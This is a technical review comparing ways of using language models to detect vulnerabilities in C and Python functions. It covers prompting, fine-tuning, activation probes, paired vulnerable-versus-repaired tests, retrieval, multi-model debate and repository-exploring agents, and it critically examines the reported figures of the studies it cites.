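In the same paper, the team calls ChatGPT the cheapest option, at $0.64 against $1.78 for SVulD and $6.17 for LineVul. But the ChatGPT figure seems to cover only the sample, because $0.64 for all 38,749 functions would be less than 0.002 cents each, too little for prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. At the sample's rate, the full test would have cost about $24, while the figures for SVulD and LineVul already include training.

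### Prompting and fine-tuning since 2025

GPT-3.5 is out of date, but later studies with other models have found similar results. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2025) tried several ways of using Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned CodeBERT and UniXcoder for comparison. They used Big-Vul and the newer PrimeVul, which has more reliable labels, and discarded benign functions at random until the two classes were equal in size. Each few-shot prompt held six labelled functions. F1 in the table is for the vulnerable class.

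| Detector | Big-Vul accuracy | Big-Vul F1 | PrimeVul accuracy | PrimeVul F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 39.9% | 0.51 | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Llama, random examples | 58.8% | 0.40 | 64.0% | 0.55 |
| Llama, examples of the same CWE type | 58.2% | 0.39 | 64.8% | 0.56 |
| Llama, similar examples | 70.0% | 0.69 | 67.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama, fine-tuned to write its verdict | 90.0% | 0.90 | 57.3% | 0.55 |
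| Llama, fine-tuned with a classification layer | 94.9% | 0.95 | 74.0% | 0.73 |
| CodeBERT | 92.0% | 0.92 | 76.1% | 0.74 |
| UniXcoder | 94.3% | 0.94 | 77.0% | 0.77 |

With the bare prompt, Llama flagged too many functions, the opposite of GPT-3.5's problem. On PrimeVul it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and 89% of the benign ones, so its F1 of 0.65 is slightly below the score from flagging every function. Adding random examples to the prompt made it flag far fewer. Examples of the same CWE type did no better than random ones, even though choosing them requires knowing the flaw's type before the detector has found it.

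Similar examples worked best, but even with them, Llama's accuracy on PrimeVul was 9 to 10 points lower than that of the two small trained detectors. The gap on Big-Vul was over 20 points, but wrong labels and duplicated code inflate scores on that dataset.

Fine-tuning did not always improve Llama's accuracy. When the fine-tuned model had to give its answer as text, its accuracy on PrimeVul was 57.3%, nearly 10 points lower than when it was given similar examples without any training. Adding a classification layer raised accuracy to 74.0%. Ouchebara and Dupont then also retrained the model briefly before each prediction, using the six most similar training functions, which raised accuracy to 76.8%. This matched the accuracy of UniXcoder, although Llama is about 64 times the size.

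Ouchebara and Dupont suggest that a prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned, and that examples mostly show the format of the answer. But similar examples scored 11 points higher than random ones on Big-Vul, which counts against the second claim. Their results also come from a single split of the data and have no confidence intervals.

UniXcoder's F1 of 0.77 is much higher than the 0.172 of SVulD, which is built on the same model, mostly because UniXcoder was tested on a set with a larger share of vulnerable functions. UniXcoder found 78% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 23% of the benign ones. With the same rates on a set where 2.9% of the functions were vulnerable, as in the MegaVul test, its precision would be about 9% and its F1 about 0.16.

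*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, from January 2026, covers more models but reports only their F1. The team tested ten open models with 6.7 to 22 billion parameters, released between August 2023 and January 2025, on a balanced version of Big-Vul. The average F1 was 0.76 after fine-tuning, 0.58 when prompted with no examples and 0.56 with two. Adding the examples lowered the scores of six models and raised those of two. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored highest after fine-tuning, at 0.93.

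Fine-tuning did not give the best detection score for every model, although the abstract says it won uniformly. CodeLlama scored 0.76 when prompted without examples and 0.75 after fine-tuning, and Gemma and CodeGemma scored slightly higher when prompted with two examples than after fine-tuning. Flagging everything as vulnerable would score 0.67 on balanced data. Most of the prompted scores are lower than that, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 scored exactly 0.67, so its result is no proof of skill either.

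The inputs make the comparison harder to trust. The prompts included the vulnerability type, a description and the CWE number, any of which might hint at the answer. For fine-tuning, the team also kept the commit messages, and a message that mentions a security fix could reveal the label.

These studies are reasonable evidence that training beats prompting for models from 2025 or earlier with up to 22 billion parameters, but they don't show that it does for stronger models.

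### What fine-tuned models learn

A trained detector can lose its lead on code from a different dataset. Guo, Patsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Outside the Comfort Zone*, fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on their own balanced set of C functions. On held-out functions from that set, its F1 was 97.1%, against 70.5% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. On PrimeVul, the same model flagged 91% of the benign functions, and its F1 was 5.4%. Flagging every function would have given an F1 of 5.2%.

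The model may have reached 97.1% by telling the functions' sources apart, since Guo and colleagues collected the vulnerable functions by hand from GitHub projects but took the benign ones from DiverseVul. Their fine-tuned CodeBERT scored lower on this dataset, at 72.5%, but generalized better to others. On Lin2017, where 44 of the 621 functions are vulnerable, its F1 was 28.3%, against 15.9% for GPT-4.

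In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) question whether a learned threshold helps. They fine-tuned three language models on five datasets each and tested them on Linux kernel code, half of it vulnerable and half repaired. The best detection score was 52.1%, barely above chance. They conclude that fine-tuning moves the threshold without changing the basis of the decision.

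One possible reason is that fine-tuned models learn what code does rather than what makes it unsafe. Code that parses network packets, for example, probably needs more security fixes than code that prints a help text, so a model could score well by recognising packet parsers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, call this the "semantic trap" and designed an experiment to detect it.

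They built two collections around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One adds 19,418 repaired versions as benign examples, and the other adds 19,418 unrelated benign functions. The team fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on nine tenths of each collection, then tested every fine-tuned model on the remaining tenth of both. The table gives the range across the five models.

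| Benign code in training | Benign code in the test | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 75–82% | 78–84% | 22–30% |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 58–59% | 72–73% | 94–95% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 56–58% | 59–68% | 46–68% |

Models trained on unrelated benign code seemed competent until they were tested on repaired functions, nearly all of which they flagged as vulnerable. Their F1 hardly shows this failure, because about 57% of the functions in that test were vulnerable and flagging everything would give an F1 of about 73%. Training on repaired versions reduced the false alarms, but accuracy stayed near 57%, the same as if the models had flagged everything. Qwen3-8B, for instance, then flagged 72% of the vulnerable functions and 62% of their repairs.

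The rate of 94 to 95% may be inflated. Both tests use the same vulnerable functions, so a model should find about as many in one as in the other. But the models trained on unrelated code found 80 to 85% in the first test and 97 to 98% in the second, probably because the team split the two collections separately. That would have put most of the second test's vulnerable functions into these models' training data, and a model that had memorised a function would also flag its near-identical repair. The bottom row of the table doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that fine-tuning taught the models little about the flaws themselves.

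Huang and colleagues also checked whether larger repairs were easier to recognise, using CodeBLEU to measure how similar the code was before and after each repair. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar. They describe the overall correlation as weak and add that small repairs are harder to spot, even for a human expert.

Fine-tuning on explanations gave mixed results. A stronger language model, given the correct label and commit message, wrote a step-by-step explanation for every function, and the five models were trained to write such explanations before classifying the code. Those trained on unrelated benign code then flagged 40 to 65% of the repaired functions as vulnerable, down from 94 to 95%. They were also less sensitive to harmless changes, such as renamed functions. But they found only 45 to 67% of the vulnerable functions in the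 test with unrelated benign code.

The experiment does not support prompting either. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 51% on unrelated code and 48% on repairs, even with its built-in reasoning. Fine-tuning with explanations raised these to 66% and 53%. The gain was larger on unrelated code, where recognising the kind of code is enough.

### Classifiers that read a language model's activations

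A newer approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the token vectors that its layers compute. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) describes Reva, a detector that uses a probe instead of prompting the model for a verdict.

Reva puts the function into a prompt along with a description of the module and the inputs an attacker controls, warnings from the static analyser Semgrep, and related code from the same file. The language model processes the prompt once and generates no text. Reva collects the activations of the function's own tokens at four layers, and a probe with 0.57 million weights computes a risk score from them. Lbath and Amini trained the probe on PrimeVul's 3,789 training pairs, each a vulnerable function and a benign version of it. One term in the training loss rewards scoring the vulnerable version higher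 than the benign one.

Reva was compared with two agents, systems that call a language model several times and gather information between calls. VulTriage makes three calls per function and VulAgent makes about nine. All three detectors used the same language models and were tested on the same 435 pairs. The table gives accuracy, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Language model | Reva | VulTriage | VulAgent |
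|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 58.9% (41.1%) | 53.6% (75.6%) | 52.2% (64.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% (40.5%) | 53.9% (75.4%) | 54.5% (32.2%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% (40.0%) | 59.2% (46.0%) | 52.8% (19.8%) |

On GLM-5.3-Flash, there is no clear difference between Reva and VulTriage (the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to +3.8 points). Reva's other leads are larger than chance would explain. Reva took about one second per function, while the agents took from two minutes to an hour and a half. Screening 1,000 functions cost about $1 with Reva, $9 to $61 with VulTriage and $63 to $307 with VulAgent.

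Lbath and Amini also tested prompting against the probe by giving each language model Reva's prompt and asking for a direct yes or no. The answers were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate than the probe's. Training therefore still helped with open models much newer than Llama-3.1, even though the trained part was tiny.

Some of Reva's lead may come from its threshold. In every row of the table, its accuracy and false positive rate add up to exactly 100%, which on a balanced test means that it flagged half of the functions. A threshold fixed in advance would be unlikely to split the functions evenly all three times. Lbath and Amini probably placed it at the middle of the test scores, which requires knowing that half of the functions are vulnerable. The agents and the direct verdicts did not have this information. The team also counted a function as benign whenever an agent failed to return a verdict.

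Reva seems to depend less on project habits than the argument for training would suggest. When Lbath and Amini made sure that no project appeared in both the training and the evaluation data, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Removing everything from the prompt except the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which could be chance. Accuracy fell more on newer code. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it was 66.2% in cross-validation on the older functions and 60.0% on the newer test set. Reva also needs access to a model's activations, so it can't use a closed model through its public interface.

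An accuracy of 60% may be close to what simple probes can achieve on single functions. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, examined the activations of eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights, using pairs of vulnerable and repaired C functions. For each layer, they computed the direction that leads from the average repaired function to the average vulnerable one:

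d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

Here v̄ and s̄ are the average activation vectors of the vulnerable and repaired functions in the training pairs. In 87 to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its repair. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports a similar 78% for a linear probe on pairs of equal length.

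Classifying one function at a time was much harder. Melo and colleagues' best linear classifier reached an AUC of only 0.648, where 0.5 is chance, and a small nonlinear network did no better. Both results can hold because functions differ from one another far more than a function differs from its repaired version. A repair moves the activations slightly, in a fairly consistent direction, but many safe functions are already further along that direction than many vulnerable ones. The same activations separated CWE types well, with a median AUC of 0.877. This fits the suspicion that the models represent what code does more clearly than whether it is safe.

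An AUC can be converted into a rough accuracy. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy on a balanced test is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.648 gives 61%, almost the same as Reva's result, although Reva used newer and larger models and a different dataset. Melo and colleagues leave open whether a more elaborate classifier could extract more.

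They suggest code review as a better use for the signal, since a proposed change comes with both the old and new versions of the code. A probe could then warn a reviewer when an edit moves the code in the riskier direction. However, their pairs contain only security fixes, and they acknowledge that the direction may partly reflect features common to code changes in general. To rule this out, they would need similar pairs from ordinary edits such as refactoring, but such pairs are scarce for C.

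## The view that neither kind can tell a flaw from its repair

Neither the fine-tuned models of Huang and colleagues nor GPT-4o as prompted by Shu and colleagues could reliably tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. Some researchers conclude that this shared failure matters more than which kind of detector ranks higher. A detector that can't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version has not learned to recognise the flaw, so its lead on other test sets must come from something else, such as the topic of the code or a well-chosen threshold.

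### The paired test

In a paired test, a detector judges both versions of a function separately, and the two verdicts are scored as a pair. For `read_name`, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Version without the length check | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | flagged | cleared |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged |

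The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs for which a detector judges both versions correctly. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, along with PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labels and no duplicates. They argue that because fixes are often small, a detector that relies on how code looks will give both versions the same verdict. For example, a detector that flags any `memcpy` with a variable length will flag both versions of `read_name`.

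The dangerous statement is often the same in both versions, as the `memcpy` is in `read_name`. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, had a language model mark the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and checked the results by hand. In 113 of the functions, the repair had left all of these statements unchanged. To classify such a pair correctly, a detector has to work out how a change elsewhere in the function affects the unchanged statements.

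F1 can hide a complete failure to do this, since flagging everything still scores 0.67 but gets no pair right. Accuracy is more informative. A pair with two identical verdicts always contributes one right and one wrong answer, so

accuracy = ½ + (C − R) / 2

where C is the pair-correct rate and R is the share of reversed pairs. The difference C − R is the net score. It is close to zero for a detector that guesses, because guessing reverses about as many pairs as it gets right.

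### PrimeVul's results in 2024

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, with 60 million to 7 billion parameters, on PrimeVul's training set. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on part of that set, and prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with either two solved examples or chain-of-thought. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of the 564 test pairs.

| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
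|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 1.1 | 12.9 | 84.8 | 1.2 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 1.8 | 11.3 | 86.2 | 0.7 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 1.6 | 12.1 | 85.1 | 1.2 |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3 | 8.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 |
| CodeGen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 10.8 | 84.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.2 | 5.3 | 91.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.7 | 13.8 | 77.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 6.2 | 4.8 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
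| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1 | 71.6 | 21.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Random guess | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.6 |

The five open models classified both functions as safe in 84 to 88% of pairs. Only about 3% of the functions in their training data were vulnerable, which is probably why they flagged so few. When the team gave errors on vulnerable functions more weight in UniXcoder's training, the model flagged both functions in 18 to 26% of pairs instead of 12%, but became no better at telling them apart. A training method that pushes apart the vectors of functions with different labels raised UniXcoder's pair-correct rate only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

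Prompted models did better than trained ones on this test. GPT-3.5 got about five times as many pairs right when prompted as it did after fine-tuning. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting had the best result, but its accuracy was only 52%. In the test by Zhou, Zhang and Lo, where the benign functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, GPT-4 had reached 75.5% with a different prompt.

Every detector scored below the random guess, and Ding and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 did no better than guessing. This is slightly too harsh, because the random guess also reversed a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, which is a small lead but more than chance would usually produce. For the fine-tuned detectors, correct pairs never outnumbered reversed pairs by more than six, so there is little sign that these detectors could tell the versions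 apart at all.

Newer models do little better when used alone. The seven that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested in 2026 got 7 to 18% of PrimeVul pairs right. *TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of its results. A detector that gets 90.8% of pairs right must classify at least 90.8% of the functions in them correctly, and the best model in the same evaluation reached only 69.5% accuracy on single functions from PrimeVul.

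### Retrieval systems on common data

Retrieval might help by showing a model an earlier flaw together with its repair, as an example of the difference it should look for. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, ran five published retrieval systems on PrimeVul's test pairs (435 in the current release), using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows pair-correct rates, with averages over the five models that gave usable answers with every system.

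| System | What it retrieves | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | Causes and repairs of known flaws | 20% | 22% |
| VulTriage | CWE descriptions with code examples | 12% | 21% |
| SVD-Bench | Similar labelled functions | 8% | 12% |
| Llama-VD | Similar labelled functions | 8% | 15% |
| GRACE | One similar labelled function | 3% | 17% |

Llama-VD is the method with six similar examples that Ouchebara and Dupont tried on Llama-3.1. Kaniewski and colleagues first repeated the original experiment, in which the benign functions were selected at random, and obtained almost the same accuracy of 67%. On pairs, the same model and method got only 12% right. GRACE with Llama-3.1 had an F1 of 0.67 but a pair-correct rate of zero, because it flagged almost everything.

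*VulTriage* (2026) originally reported 33.8% with GPT-4o. The lower figure in the new test may be due to the smaller models, most of which failed to answer in the format VulTriage requires. The comparison therefore measures how well these systems work with open models, and some of the systems might do better with a stronger model.

Kaniewski and colleagues also tested how well Vul-RAG performs when the right entry is always available to its search. They built its collection from the test pairs, so that it contained the cause and repair of each flaw being tested. The average pair-correct rate rose to 51%. Qwen3.6-27B reached 73%, compared with 14% when the collection came from the training data. Much of the difficulty thus lies in knowing which flaw to look for, but many models also failed to apply the right description when they had it.

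### Debate among several models

Another idea is to have several instances of a model criticise each other. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) presents VulTrial, a system modelled on a court, with four roles. A "security researcher" lists possible flaws, the "code author" disputes or accepts each one, a "moderator" summarises both sides, and a "review board" gives the verdict. VulTrial flags a function only if the board finds at least one flaw valid, rates it as highly severe and recommends fixing it immediately.

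With GPT-4o, VulTrial got 18.6% of the pairs right, about twice the 9.2% of a single chain-of-thought prompt. Fine-tuning the moderator on 50 pairs raised this to 22.1%. Adding a second round of debate lowered the score to 20.0%, and a third lowered it to 18.6%.

Part of VulTrial's improvement comes from giving the two versions different answers more often, whether or not those answers are right. With GPT-3.5, it got 15.6% of pairs right, which Widyasari and colleagues report as a 152% increase over the single prompt. But it also got 14.3% backwards, calling the flawed version safe and the repaired one vulnerable. Its net score, the difference between the two figures, was just over 1 point, about the same as before. With GPT-4o, the net score rose modestly, from 2.5 to 7.1 points.

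Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, built ReasonVul from three models that reason in different ways. Phi-4 checks the function against the five most relevant rules of a secure coding standard. Llama 4 compares it with the most similar known flaw and its repair. DeepSeek-V3 generates possible attacks and traces whether the code would allow them. If their answers differ, ReasonVul gives each model the others' arguments and has it answer again, for up to two rounds. If the answers still differ, ReasonVul labels the function as not vulnerable.

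ReasonVul got 40.0% of the PrimeVul pairs right. Its accuracy of 69.8% implies that it got only two of the 435 backwards, so when it gave the two versions different answers, it was seldom wrong. But it flagged 40% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. The team also trained eight detectors on PrimeVul, and these got between 3.7% and 9.0% of the same pairs right.

ReasonVul's 40% may be somewhat high. It scored 30.4% on the validation pairs that the team used to choose the number of rounds. A system rarely does better on test data than on the data used to tune it, and the gap here is about three standard errors. On JITVUL, a separate dataset that also supplies the calling code, ReasonVul scored 28.7%.

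The paper also exaggerates what the debate contributes. It reports that debate settled 389 of 542 disagreements correctly and that a majority vote would have settled only 49, but its other figures imply that the vote would have settled 330. Before debating, the three agents gave 1,526 correct verdicts, of which 654 were on functions where all three agreed. That leaves 872 correct verdicts for the 542 disputed functions. Each of these functions had either one or two correct verdicts, so 330 must have had two, which is a correct majority. Debate still did better than voting, settling 72% of the disagreements correctly compared with 61%.

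Reva, the probe that Lbath and Amini trained on the activations of newer language models, did better than those eight trained detectors. Its accuracy on the same test pairs was 59 to 60%, which corresponds to a net score of 18 to 20 points. That is higher than VulTrial's 10 points with the tuned moderator and about half of ReasonVul's 40. The three systems use different language models, so these scores can't show whether training or debate helps more.

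### A contract written from the repair

Phoenix, a system that Wang and Huang (2026) tested on the same dataset in *Security Is Relative*, scored much higher. They argue that code is safe or unsafe only relative to what its project requires of it. Phoenix therefore writes the requirement as a behavioural contract and checks the code against it.

It works in three steps, each carried out by a language model:

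1. A "slicer" compares the vulnerable and repaired versions of the function, reads the CVE description and the commit message, and cuts away everything unrelated to the flaw. This shortens the average function from 5,298 characters to 911.
2. A second model reads both shortened versions, the CVE description and the commit message. It writes a contract that the repaired version satisfies and the vulnerable one violates.
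3. A "judge" receives the contract and one shortened version at a time, and decides whether the code complies.

The contract for `read_name` might state that the function must return an error and copy nothing when a caller passes more than 16 bytes. The judge then only needs to check whether the code does this.

Phoenix got 64.4% of pairs right, using models with only 9 and 14 billion parameters. Without the contract, the judge got 19.9%, even though it still saw code cut down to the lines around the repair.

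Wang and Huang deny that this is data leakage. They point out that the judge never sees the other version, and that an auditor might also study a patch to learn what the code should have done. They add that in practice the contract could come from a project's tests, its security policy or a human expert. But in the experiment, the contract contains the difference between the two versions, which is what a detector has to find in the paired test. Pinzger and colleagues make the same objection. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no repair, CVE description or commit message to write the contract from, and Wang and Huang did not test contracts written from the vulnerable version alone.

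The 64.4% is therefore not comparable with the scores of VulTrial or ReasonVul. The closest comparison is with Vul-RAG when its collection came from the test pairs. In that experiment, the average was 51% and the best model reached 73%. Both experiments suggest that fairly small models can often check for a flaw once told what it is. This could help find further copies of a known flaw.

### Whether the pairs are too hard

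One objection to this view is that the paired test is harder than most real decisions. PrimeVul includes only pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text, and some differ by a single line. Most functions in a code base have no near-identical vulnerable version. A detector that picks out risky functions could help a reviewer even if it would also flag their repaired versions. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a pipeline of language-model agents credited with finding more than 100 CVEs, in which VulTrial makes the final decision on open-source code. VulTrial is evidently useful there despite failing on about four in five pairs, although earlier stages give it evidence that it doesn't get in the paired test.

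Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a single function may not contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. A detector can therefore be justified in labeling the flawed `read_name` safe, since the callers might check the length. Flagging the repaired version over the length is still a mistake, because the new check protects the buffer whatever the callers do.

A repaired function may also contain a different flaw, in which case flagging it is correct. Wang and Huang found a function in the mruby project that PrimeVul lists twice with identical code, once as benign after the repair of one vulnerability and once as vulnerable to another. They also examined the 97 repaired functions that Phoenix had flagged, and judged that 17 of the alarms pointed to genuine concerns. In one of these functions, from QEMU, the developers had commented that the code still needed to detect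 buffers that were too short.

The results of Pinzger and colleagues suggest that this matters a great deal for the strongest models. Their agent, which can search the whole repository, got 42.0% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right with Claude Opus 5.5. Depending on which of four language models it used, the agent flagged between 23% and 61% of the repaired functions. Under a more lenient rule, which requires a correct explanation of the flaw but forgives alarms about other flaws, the score with Opus 5.5 rose to 75.5%. Many of its alarms on repaired code were therefore about something other than the repaired flaw, though the results don't show whether those other flaws were real.

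Supporters of the paired test reply that a tool which still flags repaired code can't confirm a fix. If a developer adds the length check to `read_name` and the detector raises the same alarm, the developer can't tell whether the repair failed or the alarm is false. The alarm will probably also return with every later scan. *ObliVul* (2026) treats fewer "persistent alerts on fixed versions" as a goal for detectors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) holds that a model which truly reasons about code should clear the patched version.

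However, a developer checking a fix has both versions and could compare their scores, as Melo and colleagues propose for code review. *PatchCon* (2026), which describes a detector trained with patches, suggests something similar and gives two examples in which the score fell after the repair, from 0.74 to 0.26 and from 0.99 to 0.06.

A lower score is still weak evidence that a fix works, because the new check may be as useless as the one in the point-to-point protocol daemon. Phoenix's judge accepted a useless check in the PHP interpreter that tested whether an unsigned integer was at least zero, which is always true.

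## The view that agents have overtaken the comparison

It is easy to miss a useless check when reading code, but running the code on a suitable input exposes it at once. In most of the experiments described so far, the detector cannot run such a test, because it is given one function and asked for one verdict. The companies with the strongest models now look for vulnerabilities with agents. An agent can search a whole repository, form a hypothesis about a flaw, look for evidence against it, run the program and report only what it has confirmed. On the view that agents have overtaken the comparison, it no longer matters much whether a prompted GPT-4 or a fine-tuned CodeBERT scores higher on single functions.

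An agent could look up every caller of `read_name` and check whether any of them passes it a length that an outsider controls. It could then compile the program and call the function with an overlong name.

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) suspect that the models' training data included many of the usual test collections. Some collections also reveal the answers. In the Juliet test suite, which has over 80,000 synthetic cases, the file names include the type of flaw. They would rather judge a system by the previously unknown flaws it finds in software that people maintain and use.

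### OpenAnt, step by step

OpenAnt is an open-source system from the security company Knostic. It works in six stages, of which the first two use no language model.

1. A parser extracts every function in the repository and records which functions call which others.
2. A program identifies the entry points where outside data arrives, such as the handlers of web requests, and follows the calls from there. It discards every function that it can't reach. Each remaining function becomes a unit, together with the functions it calls, up to three levels deep.
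3. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 explores the code around each unit and assigns the unit to one of four classes. Only units that it considers exploitable from outside go on to the next stage.
4. Claude Opus 4 reads each of these units and answers three questions: what the code does, where its input comes from and what risk may follow. It then picks one of five ratings, among them "vulnerable", "protected" and "safe".
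5. The same model plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no access to the server and no administrator's rights. It must try several approaches, even against units rated safe, and write down what stops each one. A flaw counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker.
6. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a test for each surviving finding, and OpenAnt runs the test in an isolated container for up to two minutes. If the test itself breaks, the model receives the error message and can correct it, up to three times.

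The unit for `read_name` would contain `store_name`, which it calls, but not the functions that call `read_name`. The agent in stage 3 would have to look up those callers to find out whether they check the length.

Korda and Evron ran OpenAnt on eight open-source projects in six languages, without any manual steps in between.

| Project | Functions | Reachable | Exploitable (stage 3) | Flagged (stage 4) | Survived the attack test (stage 5) | Reproduced (stage 6) |
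|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 15,232 | 390 | 49 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Flowise | 3,564 | 303 | 160 | 129 | 85 | 64 |
| n8n | 16,009 | 794 | 196 | 118 | 62 | 49 |
| WordPress | 12,177 | 393 | 93 | 67 | 20 | 13 |
| Four others | 17,150 | 401 | 88 | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| All eight | 64,132 | 2,281 | 586 | 376 | 190 | 144 |

In Stage 4, a prompted model still judges a piece of code, though with more context than one function. It flagged 64% of the units, and the simulated attacker then rejected about half of those findings. So single verdicts are still weak within the agent, which follows them with further checks.

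Korda and Evron describe the 144 reproduced findings as independent validation of stage 5, which seems too strong. A model from the same family wrote both the tests and the environments they ran in, and a test run in an inaccurate environment could confirm a flaw that the real program doesn't have. The paper reports no confirmation from the projects' maintainers. Also, 113 of the 144 findings come from Flowise and n8n, two platforms on which users build and run automated workflows, and the platforms' maintainers might regard some of the reported behaviour as intended.

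### Gathering context with DREA and CLEAR

While OpenAnt's second stage attaches the same kind of context to every function, DREA (Sun and Meng, 2026), which was built for Python, chooses the context according to the suspected flaw. A "planner" reads the function, generates a hypothesis and requests specific facts, such as where the project checks permissions. An "explorer", a smaller model running locally, finds them with four read-only tools that list, match, search and open files. The planner then revises its hypothesis and requests more facts, typically for about ten rounds. Unlike OpenAnt, DREA never runs the program.

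One of the paper's examples is CVE-2021-43781, in a Python package for managing draft records. The function that publishes a draft calls a permission check first, so it looks safe when read alone. The explorer found that neighbouring functions check permission for the specific draft, while this one only checks permission to publish in general.

Sun and Meng tested DREA on 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, each with its full repository, and compared it with the same models given only the function. Figures in the table are percentages, except the net scores, which are in points.

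| Planner | Pair-correct rate, function only | Pair-correct rate, DREA | Net score, function only | Net score, DREA | False positive rate, function only | False positive rate, DREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 42 | 7 | 35 | 32 | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 34 | 11 | 21 | 43 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 30 | 17 | 25 | 25 | 28 |

If the two runs were independent, the standard error of each difference in the pair-correct rate would be about 6 points. DeepSeek's gain of 23 points is far larger than that. The other two models' gains of 8 and 9 points could be due to chance, although all three models improved.

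Access to the repository does not by itself explain DeepSeek's gain. When a single DeepSeek agent explored the repository itself with the same tools, it got only 24% of the pairs right and flagged 64% of the repaired functions. Sun and Meng suspect that the raw code overwhelmed it, since it had to process 442,000 tokens per function, compared with 88,000 for DREA's planner. They caution that the two set-ups also use different models to explore the repository.

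More searching did not help either. DREA with DeepSeek used 37% more tokens on the vulnerable functions it missed than on those it caught. A separate model compared DREA's explanations with the CVE records and found that only 36 of the 80 explanations for correct alarms described the documented flaw.

Unlike DREA's evaluation, the one in *CLEAR* (Yun, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trained detector. CLEAR is an agent only in a limited sense, since it neither searches the repository nor runs code. It takes its context from a graph of past flaws. For each vulnerable function in the training data, a language model records the entry point, the precondition for the flaw, its root cause and the purpose of the repair. The graph links these items to each other and to similar items from other flaws.

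Four agents analyse each new function. A "collector" extracts its entry point, retrieves the five most similar entry points from the graph, follows their links and drops whatever seems irrelevant. A "claim" agent uses what remains to propose a flaw, a "critic" tries to refute the proposal, and a "judge" decides. The table gives the results, in per cent, on 433 PrimeVul pairs. VulTrial, the simulated court, ran on GPT-4o mini in this test.

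| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned | 6.2 | 64.7 | 28.4 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| VulTrial | 8.3 | 76.7 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| CLEAR with GPT-4o mini | 19.2 | 4.6 | 67.7 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| CLEAR with GPT-5 mini | 27.5 | 3.2 | 61.4 | 7.9 | 19.6 |

With GPT-4o mini, CLEAR got three times as many pairs right as UniXcoder, but it also reversed 37 pairs where UniXcoder reversed three. CLEAR's lead in net score is 5 points with a standard error of nearly 3, so it could be due to chance. With GPT-5 mini the lead is 14 points, which is well beyond chance. The GPT-4o mini version also flagged only 24% of the vulnerable functions.

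In the experiment meant to show the value of the graph, the agents without it got 8% of the pairs right and reversed 40%. A system that merely lacked information would reverse about as many pairs as it got right, as VulTrial nearly did with the same language model. Something in the version without the graph must have pushed the verdicts the wrong way, so that version is a poor baseline.

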